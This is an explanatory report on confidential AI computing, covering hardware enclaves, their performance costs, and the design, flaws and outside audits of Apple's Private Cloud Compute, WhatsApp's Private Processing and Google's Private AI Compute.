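For models that need a graphics chip, Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to that chip. The trust domain and the chip first establish shared encryption keys. The trust domain then encrypts data and places it in shared memory, and the chip copies it out and decrypts it. The host carries the encrypted data between the two but cannot decrypt it.

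The phone, or a service acting for it, now has to verify both Intel's quote for the trust domain and a separate report signed by the graphics chip. The root of trust therefore includes Nvidia as well as Intel.

Protection varies between chip generations. Chrapek and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so it relies on blocking access. It also lacks encryption on NVLink, the fast connection between graphics chips, which makes it poorly suited to confidential models that need several chips. The newer Blackwell generation adds both kinds of encryption.

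Copying data through shared memory is slow. Intel has developed TDX Connect, which would let a trust domain exchange data directly with a device, but *EnclaveX* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chips did not yet support it.

Even with both chips protected, an assistant may send data outside them. Forough and colleagues warn that the assistant's search tools and connections to other services can lie outside the enclave even when the model runs inside it.

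### What confidential AI costs to run

In recent measurements, protection reduced a server's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second each system produced with protection on.

| Test | Hardware | Model and workload | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors with TDX, no graphics chip | Llama 2 7B, various loads | Under 10% |
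| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD processor | Llama 2 7B, various loads | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 with TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with TDX, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with TDX, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
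| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s with TDX, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with TDX, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | 2.8–3.6% |

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a configuration that anyone can rent from Google Cloud. They calculate the two losses, 17.7 and 21.1 percent, as a share of the slower, protected speed, which shows how much extra capacity an operator would need. The first word of an answer also took 21.8 percent longer to arrive with Mistral and 27.8 percent longer with Qwen, a delay users would notice. With Qwen, the protected server stopped improving at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary server continued to improve up to 40.

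The best explanation of why the figures differ so much comes from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They found that the graphics chip calculates at nearly full speed, and that the delay comes from communicating with it. Each command that the processor sends to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. If generating the next token for a group of requests takes *n* commands, the added delay is roughly

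*D* = *n* × 12 microseconds.

In one test, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model needed about 185 commands per step, for a predicted delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, added to a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by combining many commands into one. In the Qwen3-8B test, protection also forced the standard software to wait for each result before preparing the next step. Modified software removes that wait.

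Models that run on several chips lose additional performance because the chips must encrypt what they send each other. Much of this traffic occurs while the model reads the prompt, so the loss is proportionally smaller when the answer is long. On eight B200s, it fell from about 14 percent for answers of 256 tokens to low single digits for answers of 2,048 tokens. The loss for a short explanation of a photographed letter would be closer to 14 percent.

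Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low slowdown figures, and they measured speed without testing security. Their results are still useful because their paired runs on the same machine differed only in the protection. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes of their slowdown, so it isn't clear how much of it better software would remove. They suggest that operators of similar servers start by reserving 15 to 25 percent more capacity.

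For a small model, it may be cheapest to use TDX processors without a graphics chip. Chrapek and colleagues, whose work Intel supported, found that a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as TDX processors alone when running Llama 2 7B for a few requests at a time. The processors' cost advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests or with longer prompts. Users of a service that runs on processors alone also don't have to trust Nvidia's chip and firmware.

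## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, on its own chips and on Google's cloud

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system that handles Apple Intelligence requests too large for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple introduced it in 2024 on servers with its own chips, and in June 2026 extended it to Google's data centres, where it relies on Intel TDX. Apple aims to prevent anyone except the user, including its own staff, from reading the data in a request.

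The system now handles pictures and sound as well as text. In July 2026, Apple's security guide for PCC had chapters on describing home security camera recordings, looking up objects in images and generating speech, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents.

### One request, from the phone to the server and back

Suppose an iPhone owner pastes the text of a hospital letter into Apple's Notes app and asks for a summary. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of request by reverse-engineering Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone 16.

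A program on the device first decides whether a local model can do the job. In the researchers' tests on macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the device, but summarising a text, turning it into a list and suggesting a reply to an email all went to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The device does not notify the owner when it uses PCC, although an iPhone can keep a record to check afterwards. The researchers found no setting that limits Apple Intelligence to local models. They also write that PCC receives all of a user's emails once Apple Intelligence is on, but their table lists Mail's automatic previews as local.

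The summary of the letter needs PCC, so the request continues as follows.

1. The phone needs tokens that show it may use the service. It has already identified itself to an Apple identity service and received a long-lived token. It exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens, through a relay that another company runs.
2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work across servers, gives the phone a short list of PCC servers that are probably free.
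3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and confirms that the server's measurement appears in a public transparency log. It rejects any server that fails.
4. The phone encrypts the letter, the instruction and the model settings so that only the remaining servers can decrypt them. It sends the result through the relay with a one-time token attached, which a gateway checks.
5. One of the servers decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the summary.
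6. The server deletes the letter and the summary.

The phone encrypts the request once with one key, then encrypts that key separately for each server it has accepted. The relay, load balancer and gateway have none of the private keys, so they cannot read the request.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements for this system, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

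### Stateless computation

The first requirement is that PCC use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards. The program that runs the model deletes the data when it finishes, and PCC regularly recycles the memory in which it handles requests in case any data remains. The server's Secure Enclave also creates a new random key for the storage drive at every restart and never saves the old one, so anything left on the drive becomes unreadable.

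Ordinary software handles the deletion, and Dittmar and colleagues point out that cryptography alone cannot force a server to delete anything. They sent more than 40,000 requests and found no sign that earlier ones influenced later replies. This is consistent with Apple's promise to delete data, but a server could keep a copy of a request without using it in later replies.

Some of PCC's newer features keep more information than the original description suggests. The July chapter list includes an agent for longer conversations with "bounded cross-request state", meaning limited information carries over from one request to the next.

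Apple Reference Image, a feature announced in September 2026, certifies that a photo came from a real iPhone camera. Husain and Nguyen (2026) explain in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that the phone uploads the complete raw image, and that PCC checks the camera's signature before developing the image into a JPEG. Apple says it cannot access the raw photo. But according to its privacy notice, PCC sends Apple the sensor's identifier and selected details about the photo, and Apple may keep some records, such as photo IDs, after the user turns the feature off.

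Husain and Nguyen also tested whether a phone's checks could detect a server program that secretly kept information from each photo. They built a small imitation of PCC's checks on ordinary computers and tested two programs against them. Both programs resized each photo and returned it, but the second also kept part of a gradient, the set of numbers that a neural network calculates to learn from an example. The researchers listed both programs in their imitation log. Both passed every check, and for each of the 27 photos, the two programs returned identical files.

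The gradient was almost as good as a copy. For a single photo and one neuron in the first layer of a simple network, let *G* be the gradient for the neuron's weights, *g* the gradient for its bias (a constant that the neuron adds) and *x* the list of pixel values. Then

*G* = *g* × *x*, so *x* = *G* / *g*, provided that *g* is not zero.

This division used about 48 KB per photo to recover the version that the network had processed, with no visible error. That version was only 64 by 64 pixels but could still show a face.

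Husain and Nguyen did not test Apple's servers or claim that Apple learns from anyone's photos. Their task was also easier than it would be on PCC, because their second program could save files freely, whereas PCC makes its storage unreadable at each restart and restricts what can leave the server. A release that secretly learned from photos would need a way to get the gradient out, and outside researchers could look for one in the published software. Husain and Nguyen want Apple to adopt an explicit rule against learning from these photos and to let independent reviewers confirm that the program has only the storage and network access it needs.

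### Enforceable guarantees

Apple's second requirement is that technical limits, not only company policy, protect the data. As an example of relying on policy alone, Apple describes a load balancer that decrypts traffic and ends up logging thousands of users' requests while engineers investigate a fault. PCC avoids this by not giving load balancers the decryption keys.

The server can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave loads the list of approved code, and nothing can add to the list while the server is running. The Secure Enclave also protects the private keys that decrypt requests, so an attacker who took over other software could not copy the keys to another machine.

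Apple wrote in Swift the software that receives and distributes requests. Like Rust, Swift prevents many memory errors. The initial processing of requests runs in its own area of memory because a malicious request would reach this stage first.

### No privileged runtime access

At an ordinary cloud company, engineers can log in to a faulty server to inspect it, and so can anyone who steals their passwords. Apple's third requirement rules this out. PCC's software has no remote login and no debugging tools, and its servers cannot enter the developer mode that would allow them.

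Apple still has to know whether its servers are working, but PCC has no general-purpose log where a program could write a user's text by mistake. Only predefined kinds of measurements and messages can leave a server, and several layers of review are meant to keep personal data out of them. Apple uses similarly fixed message types for exclaves on the iPhone, which depend on the same kind of review.

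### Non-targetability

Apple's fourth requirement is that an attacker who has compromised one server, perhaps by opening it up, cannot steer a chosen person's requests to that server.

Apple also protects the servers physically. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. The server must go through all these steps before it receives the certificate that phones require.

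The rest of the defence hides who sent the request. The phone sends it through a relay run by another company, which receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. The relay forwards the request without the address to Apple's servers, which can read it. This works as long as Apple and the relay company do not share what they know with each other.

The tokens could also identify the user, so Apple issues them with blind signatures, which let a service sign something it cannot see. In simplified form, the phone picks a random token *t* and a random number *r*. Apple has a public key (*e*, *n*) and a private key *d*. Working with remainders after division by *n*:

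1. The phone sends *t* × *r*ᵉ, which hides *t*.
2. Apple signs it by raising it to the power *d*, which gives *t*ᵈ × *r*.
3. The phone divides by *r* and has *t*ᵈ, a valid signature on *t*.

When the phone later uses the token, Apple can verify the signature but has never seen *t* before, so it cannot tell which user received the token.

Encrypting each request for only a few servers limits the damage from a compromised one. If PCC has *N* servers and a phone encrypts each request for *k* of them chosen at random, one compromised server can decrypt *k*/*N* of all requests. With 20 servers out of 10,000, that would be 0.2 percent. The load balancer favors free servers, so its choice is not purely random, but it has no information about the user that it could use to bias the choice.

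Dittmar and colleagues found that the token system did not fully match its description. An extra value stored with each one-time token can show which long-lived token it came from. Anyone who had that value and both tokens could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request. A compromised server could still group the requests it received from one phone. The tokens would not reveal whose phone it was, but the letter itself might.

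In tests with their own devices, Dittmar and colleagues also found that PCC accepted some one-time tokens between two and five times and accepted tokens from two different devices together. It did not verify the signature on the long-lived token, although the published source code contains that check. These gaps mostly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service, but the missing check also matters to anyone relying on the source code, because the live servers behaved differently. The researchers reported their findings to Apple before publication. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

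### Verifiable transparency

Apple's fifth requirement is that outsiders can verify the other four and confirm that the live servers run the software they inspected. Apple makes this confirmation possible by adding the measurement of every release to the transparency log that phones check.

Logs of this kind usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. The operator hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. Changing or removing any entry changes the root. To prove that a log of *n* entries contains a particular release, the operator needs only about log₂ *n* hashes, or ten for a log of 1,024 entries. Someone who kept last month's root can also check that this month's log has only added to the old one. A dishonest operator might still show one log to phones and another to researchers, so it helps if many people compare roots.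 Apple's research tools include one for checking the log's consistency.

The log's fingerprints show that a release exists, but researchers need the software itself to learn what it does. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry or when the related software updates come out, whichever is sooner. Phones could therefore send letters and photos to a release for almost three months before any outsider could read it.

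### The flaw that earned a $150,000 reward

Apple's openness led to the discovery of a serious flaw, CVE-2026-20685. Amir reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026) that Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found it. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the flaw was in the program that prepares a PCC server during startup, before the services that enforce its normal restrictions are running. An attacker could use the flaw to write files with full administrative rights. Selmanaj used it to redirect the server's telemetry, the data it reports about its own operation, to an outside computer.

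The attack required more access than an ordinary internet user has. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, specifies "a privileged network position". The US cybersecurity agency CISA classed it as an attack from a neighbouring network and rated its severity 6.5 out of 10. PCC is supposed to withstand people who might have such a position, such as a dishonest insider at the data centre or someone who has already broken into Apple's internal network.

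Selmanaj found and demonstrated the flaw in the research version of PCC that Apple provides for Macs, not on a live server. Apple fixed it in release 5E290.3 of the server software. The official record lists every earlier release as affected, so live servers probably had the flaw too. When the record appeared on 18 May 2026, CISA listed no known exploitation.

Sentry's account, ThreatCluster's *Apple's Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) and Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* all describe a leak of telemetry, not of what users wrote or what the model answered. The reward doesn't show whether users' requests or the model's answers also leaked, because Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* sets the same $150,000 maximum for an attack from a privileged network position that exposes either a user's request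 or other sensitive information about the user. Someone able to write files with full administrative rights might also have done more than Selmanaj demonstrated.

A phone could not have detected the flaw through attestation, because the vulnerable releases were genuine, approved and in the log. An outsider could run the same software and look for mistakes, which is what helped.

### The extension to Google Cloud

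Apple built PCC around its own chips, but the model Apple ran on it was weaker than the leading ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dittmar and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 16.7 to 22.8 percent higher than the model PCC was running between December 2025 and March 2026. On 8 June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced new models built with the technology behind Gemini. The most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use, would run on Nvidia graphics chips in Google Cloud, while other requests would stay on Apple's servers.

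The five requirements are the same, but Apple has to meet them with other companies' hardware. Intel TDX isolates the virtual machine, and confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips extends the protection to the model's calculations. Google adds its Titan security chip. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Titan sits between a server's startup memory and the parts that load from it, so it can check the first software that runs.

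Apple does not rely on TDX alone to keep out a hostile host, partly because of side channels, so it also includes the host's software in the trusted computing base. That software must meet the same rules on publication and staff access as the software inside the virtual machine. Google describes the host software as an open-source system that the two companies built together. Exploiting the worst flaw in Google's second TDX review required control of the hypervisor. On PCC, an attacker would also have to get an altered hypervisor past the checks on host software.

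Apple adds three protections for the hardware and the keys.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. A genuine Intel chip can sign a valid report anywhere, even in a stranger's building or after someone has extracted its keys through a physical attack. The ledger can expose a server that does not belong to PCC. Apple did not explain in its announcement whether each phone checks the ledger or whether Apple and outside auditors do.

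If an attacker could extract user data by compromising a component, that component's software attestation must depend on at least two separate roots of trust from independent companies. If an attacker has a probability *p* of defeating one and *q* of defeating the other, and the two are independent, the probability of defeating both is *p* × *q*, or 0.01 percent when each is 1 percent. But someone with physical access to a server could attack both chips in the same visit, so the real risk is probably higher than *p* × *q*.

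Attackers can send anything to the software that receives requests. On Google's cloud, PCC therefore keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input. On Apple's own servers, the Secure Enclave holds the keys. A bug in the software that handles requests should not be enough to steal the keys, although it could still expose the requests being processed at the time.

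A second root of trust makes it harder to pass off a fake server as genuine. It does less to protect a document once it reaches the server, because both the Intel processor and the Nvidia chip may handle readable data, and a flaw in either could expose it. Husain and Nguyen make a similar point, that users now have to trust more companies, firmware and supply chains.

### Whether the Google version is finished

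In June, Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would move gradually towards its full set of protections during the summer preview. It did not say which protections would come last. It also promised an update to the PCC security guide and details of a research programme later in the year.

The guide has changed since then, but apparently without the promised update. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) describes a revision on 7 July that added 45 sentences and expanded the description of the existing design principles. The chapter list from that day includes no chapter on Google Cloud. ConductAtlas recorded a smaller change on 14 August and rated its importance as low. In November, Husain and Nguyen still relied on the June announcement to describe the Google version, while citing the guide for the original one.

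Apple does not appear to have announced that the protections are complete, though they may well be, since the preview period is over. Until Apple publishes the technical details, outsiders cannot assess how the ledger, the two roots of trust and the key machine work together.

### Apple's control over approval

The oldest criticism of PCC is that Apple approves its own servers. The security company Trail of Bits argued in *PCC* (2024), its response to the original announcement, that enclaves and attestation offer users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple makes the chips, certifies the servers, signs the software and writes the phone software that checks all of this.

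On Google Cloud, attestation depends on hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google, so it should be harder for Apple alone to fake a server. But Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a blog post from June 2026, objects that Apple has kept the signing key for this software while giving up its own Secure Enclave on the servers.

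The log cannot stop Apple from approving a harmful release under a court order, but non-targetability makes it hard for Apple to send one suspect's requests to a special server. Apple would have to put the release where many people's requests might reach it, which gives researchers a better chance of noticing. The remaining weak point is the 90-day delay, since a court order might be carried out in much less time.

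### Software that outsiders cannot rebuild

Apple publishes the source code of some security-critical parts of PCC, but nobody outside the company can compile it and obtain exactly the software that runs on the servers. A process that allowed this, called a reproducible build, would let outsiders confirm that the program identified by attestation came from source code they can read.

Apple's omission is common. *They don't care about this* (2026) examined 115 projects that use trusted execution environments, interviewed 12 developers who work with Intel SGX, and found that most of the projects lacked reproducible builds. However, it is reasonable to hold PCC to a stricter standard than most of these projects, because Apple presents public verification as one of its main advantages.

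Without a reproducible build, researchers have to examine the finished programs, which is slower than reading source code. Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple has also removed the symbols, the names that help a reader understand what each part does. But the phone checks these finished programs and the server runs them, so a researcher who finds a problem in one doesn't have to wonder whether the source code differed from what runs.

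Apple's answer to both criticisms is to give outsiders several ways to check its work.

| What Apple offers | What outsiders can check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Published server software | How each release behaves | May appear up to 90 days after the log entry |
| Research version for Macs | How a release runs, including with changes | Startup and the kernel differ slightly from a live server |
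| Partial source code | Selected parts, including attestation and log filtering | Does not rebuild into the published software |
| Rewards of up to $1 million | Any part of the system | Depends on someone looking and finding a flaw |
| SOC 3 audit | How Apple sets up, verifies and protects its servers | Gives no opinion on the AI services |

For the Google version, Apple has also promised researchers access to live servers in a research mode. This would let them study how a real Intel processor, Nvidia chip and Titan chip behave together, which they cannot do with the Mac version.

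SOC 3 is a type of audit report in which a company describes its controls and an independent accountant tests whether they worked. Ernst & Young audits PCC, and Apple publishes a new report every quarter covering the previous 12 months. The audit is useful because it covers things no one can learn from software, such as whether staff followed the procedures for inspecting and certifying servers. It does not cover what happens to a user's letter once the model receives it.

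Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the year ending 30 April 2026, more than five weeks before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

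## Outside audits of WhatsApp's and Google's private AI servers

Meta and Google run servers for private AI requests that resemble Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Both companies hired outside security firms to look for flaws, and the reports are public. Meta's Private Processing applies AI to WhatsApp messages, which are end-to-end encrypted, so normally only the people in a conversation can read them. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on personal data that a phone would otherwise have to process itself.

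### What each service accepts

Private Processing began with text. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes a feature that sends a batch of WhatsApp messages to Meta's model and returns a summary. heise online's *Writing Help* describes another that helps people word their messages. WhatsApp also offers Incognito Chat, a private conversation with Meta AI. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that in May 2026 this chat accepted only text and could not generate images, though Meta may have changed this since. By July, Meta was testing Side Chat, which TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026) describes as a private side conversation in which the assistant can use the context of an existing chat.

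Google's service takes in much more. Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), lists "audio context", end-to-end encrypted messages and the contents of the phone's screen. NCC Group's review report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), adds emails and photos. Screen contents may be the hardest of these for a user to control, because a screen can show a bank balance or a friend's message next to whatever the assistant needs.

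### What Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system

WhatsApp's Private Processing uses confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, with Nvidia graphics chips in confidential mode. WhatsApp checks a server's attestation before sending it any messages. Trail of Bits began its review in late January 2025, before the launch, and delivered a draft report in early March. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. The high-severity issues could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections.

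Before the launch, Meta fully fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all rated low or informational in severity, and explained each decision in an appendix to the report. In April 2026, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* drew four lessons from the audit. Each concerns a way WhatsApp could have accepted the attestation of a server that exposed messages.

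One flaw involved settings that the enclave loaded after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have altered these settings to make the enclave run extra code that copied every message to another server, without changing the measurement. Meta now limits the characters that the settings can contain and rejects settings it knows to be dangerous. Trail of Bits advises developers either to measure everything an enclave loads or to treat anything unmeasured as hostile. Meta took the second approach, so the protection depends on its checks covering every dangerous setting.

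The measurement also omitted the tables that describe the hardware available to a virtual machine. The host supplies these tables, and a hostile hypervisor could have used false ones to gain access to protected memory, including messages and encryption keys. Meta wrote a new startup program that verifies the tables. Tampering with them now changes the measurement, so WhatsApp can detect it. This fix is stronger than the one for the settings because Meta doesn't have to anticipate what an attacker might write.

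WhatsApp checked whether a server had AMD's latest security patches, but it took the patch level from the attestation report, where the firmware supplies its own version number. Compromised firmware could therefore report a newer version than the real one. Researchers had publicly extracted encryption keys from older versions, so an attacker could have used known methods. The rule that Intel's customers use, that every component's version must be at least the required minimum, has the same weakness if a component can set its own version number. WhatsApp now takes the patch level from a certificate signed by AMD and compares it with a minimum set in the app.

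The fourth flaw, which Trail of Bits rated high, was that attestation reports could be reused because they contained neither a time nor a random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its report and keys, then run a fake server anywhere, indefinitely. This could have exposed everyone who later reached the fake server, rather than only the connection whose keys were stolen. Meta now puts a random value from each new connection into the report. Trail of Bits recommends that designers go further and tie the attestation to a record of the whole exchange that sets up the connection.

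Attackers could have exploited any of these flaws without breaking AMD's encryption. Trail of Bits blames the way Meta built and deployed the system, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. It also says Meta could have caught many of the flaws by testing what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input.

Some problems were harder to fix. Meta had made progress towards reproducible builds but had not fully achieved them, and Apple's system also lacks them. AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks, so Meta had to restrict which processors WhatsApp trusts. Meta now publishes the identities of authorised machines in an outside log, much as Apple keeps a ledger of its hardware at Google.

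NCC Group reviewed the WhatsApp summary feature separately, starting in the same month. The 21 issues it found brought the total to 49, according to heise online. NCC Group notes that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps the transparency log for Meta. The log covers the enclave software and fingerprints of the prompts, the standing instructions that Meta gives the model. Including the prompts is sensible because a company could change what a model does with people's messages by changing only its instructions.

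### Why the services hide who sent a request

As in Apple's system, hiding the sender makes it hard for an attacker who has broken into one server, or a company ordered to monitor one user, to pick out a particular person's requests.

WhatsApp and Google both send requests through relays run by other companies. WhatsApp uses Fastly, and Google uses Fastly and Cloudflare. Like Apple, both services use blind-signed tokens to confirm that a request comes from a genuine phone. Google's version divides the information as follows.

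| Party | What it learns about the sender | Can it read the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's token server | The phone's device certificate | No |
| Cloudflare or Fastly | The phone's internet address | No |
| Google's AI servers | Whatever the request itself reveals | Yes, in protected machines |

The relay doesn't keep users anonymous if the service can mark their requests in another way. Three of the medium-severity issues that Trail of Bits found in Private Processing concerned the anonymous tokens or the keys that protect requests, and two of them could have let someone identify users through changes of key. Users are anonymous only among those who share the same key. If a service divides *N* users equally among *k* keys, each request could have come from any of *N*/*k* users. A user who receives a unique key is no longer anonymous. Meta fixed these issues at least in part, since the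 ones it left open were all of low or informational severity.

### NCC Group's review of Google

Google hired NCC Group in the spring of 2025. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work: 21 on the overall design, 20 on attestation and encryption, 44 on other selected components and 15 on the public report. They recorded 11 findings, of which three were medium risk, four low and four informational.

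The two reviews covered different things, which may partly explain why Google's result looks much better than WhatsApp's 28 issues. Anderson and colleagues did not examine the AMD platform on which Google's confidential virtual machines run, or the phone apps that use the service. WhatsApp's problems with hardware tables and patch levels arose where the enclave meets the AMD platform and where the app checks the server, so the review could have missed similar flaws in Google's system.

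#### The timing weakness in the relay

The most notable finding was that someone inside Google might work out who had sent a request by comparing when the phone contacted the token server, which recognises the device, with when a request reached an AI server shortly afterwards. If nobody else was using the service at that moment, both must have come from the same person.

Other users provide cover. Suppose their requests arrive at a rate of λ per second, and the timing of the earlier steps narrows the phone's own request to a window of *w* seconds. The number of requests that could be the right one is then roughly

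*A* = 1 + λ × *w*.

A two-second window would contain about 2,000 requests if they arrived at 1,000 per second, but usually only one if they arrived ten seconds apart.

Unusual habits reduce this cover. For example, Anderson and colleagues note that a person who regularly uploads documents would send large requests, which would stand out and could be linked to the same device over time. Google's encryption hides a message's content but not its length, because the system adds no padding to make short and long messages look alike. Users who send photographs or scanned letters could therefore be easier to pick out than those who type short questions.

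Google replied that the risk was theoretical, and that the large number of simultaneous users made it hard to match a request to a person. Anderson and colleagues agreed that the risk would be difficult to exploit and rated its exploitability low. They still called timing the most prominent risk to users' privacy, because a lone insider could in principle attempt it and would probably not be noticed. They understood that Google was developing a further defence.

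Google and a relay company could also identify users by combining their records. Anderson and colleagues rated this risk as informational, partly because combining the records would breach the companies' contract, and thought it would most likely happen through a court order.

#### How Google checks its own servers

In the design that NCC Group reviewed, the phone did not compare the server's measurement with a public log. It relied on Google's internal systems to make the check:

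1. The phone's software already contains a public key for the service, and the phone sets up a connection that only a system able to use the matching private key can read.
2. Keystore, a Google system that stores keys, holds the private key. It will use the key only for a server that presents a valid authorisation token.
3. Borg Prime, which manages the tasks on Google's network, issues that token after it has verified the server's attestation.

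A rogue administrator acting alone should not be able to defeat this system, because separate procedures protect Keystore, Borg Prime and the AI chips. Google as a company could do so, for example by making Borg Prime approve a server that copied users' data elsewhere. Only the relay would then give an individual some protection. Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable, since Google designs and builds the chips that read the data.

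That is true of the chips but may not be true of the rest of the system. Adding a hidden way for data to leave a chip would take far more time and many more people than issuing a false token. If phones checked each server's software against a public log, Google would have to defeat that check to secretly run an unlisted program. But Google also writes Android, so Pixel owners already depend on the company as a whole, even when a model runs locally.

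The consultants found several weaknesses in the attestation code. Google's method of verifying the phones' own certificates was fragile and possibly insecure. The library that sets up connections did not check a complete record of the setup exchange, a gap similar to the one Trail of Bits warned about. Both findings were low risk, and Google was designing a fix for the second. One function in the library also reported success even if no attestation had been verified. This should not happen in normal use, but a bug elsewhere might trigger it, so Anderson and colleagues recommended that the function fail instead.

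Two medium-risk findings concerned the same library, which let an attacker use up a program's memory by sending too much data. This could have stopped the service but would not have exposed anyone's information. Google said it was addressing both findings.

#### What the reviewers had to take on trust

NCC Group had limited access to Google's internal systems. Google crashed three programs during a video demonstration to show that a crashing program would not save users' data to disk. Its crash tool still displayed error messages, which might contain private text if a program wrote any into them. Google said it automatically removes such text and runs automated tests to check the removal, but acknowledged that it could not rule out bugs.

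The consultants also looked through more than 370 internal services that Private AI Compute was allowed to contact. They found few obvious privacy concerns, but they reviewed each service only lightly because there were so many. The restrictions on which services it can contact guard only against accidents, since a malicious program could ignore them.

At the time, outsiders could check even less. Google published fingerprints of its server programs in a public ledger, but an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to verify them. It was also unclear whether some programs relied on settings that the ledger omitted. Trail of Bits had found its first problem at WhatsApp in such omitted settings. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, still described Google's assurances as difficult to verify because the software was closed and outsiders could not inspect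 the finished programs. Pixel owners can, however, see in their network logs when a phone has used the service.

### Google's plan for a lasting memory

Google called its 2025 system "ephemeral by design" and said that it discarded data when a session ended, so the servers would have no old requests to give anyone who wanted them. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, published on 23 September 2026, announced a plan to keep some of that data.

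The purpose is to let an assistant remember earlier conversations across all of a person's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google considers stored lists of facts and preferences too limited for this. One example is someone who views assembly instructions through smart glasses and later opens them on a laptop. Google presented such uses as possibilities and had not yet turned them into products.

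Each user would have a separate encrypted database on Google's servers, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. When the model needs data from it, the device would open an encrypted connection to an enclave. The enclave would decrypt the data in its protected memory, answer the request, add anything new and re-encrypt the database.

This should still keep the stored data from Google's staff, and a court order served on Google would produce only an encrypted copy. If a user destroyed every copy of the key, the data would be unreadable even if Google failed to delete it. But with a lasting memory, a successful attack on an enclave might expose months of earlier conversations if the enclave had decrypted them. Under the older design, the attacker would obtain only the request being processed.

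The security of the user's devices also becomes more important, because spyware that obtained the key from a phone, or used the phone to open the connection, might be able to read information the person had entered on a laptop.

A lasting memory also works against a feature of the original design that NCC Group had praised: the servers could not tell whether two requests came from the same person. To continue an earlier conversation, a server has to find the right database, and a person's requests could be linked through it even if their name stayed hidden. Google would need an additional technique to prevent this, such as hiding which database an enclave has opened. Apple has a milder version of the same problem because its agent carries limited information between requests.

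Google published the plan with an updated technical brief and the results of another independent audit. It also said that devices would be able to verify that the server software was authentic and unaltered before sending personal data. If outside researchers can also inspect that software, the two checks would answer much of the earlier criticism.

### The dispute over AI in encrypted messaging

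Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) presents the system as a way to offer useful AI while keeping messages private. The feature is optional. Meta says that nobody, including Meta, can access the messages, and it promised that independent researchers would be able to keep verifying this. Private Processing is a large improvement over pasting a conversation into an ordinary chatbot, which WhatsApp users can already do to get a summary but which lets the chatbot's operator read all of it.

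In *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz argues more broadly for confidential AI. Court orders, such as the one in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, could expose intimate parts of millions of people's conversations. Someone who fears this may avoid asking about a worrying symptom. Barczentewicz supports giving conversations with AI legal protection similar to professional secrecy, but thinks the argument for it is strongest when companies back their promises with a technical barrier.

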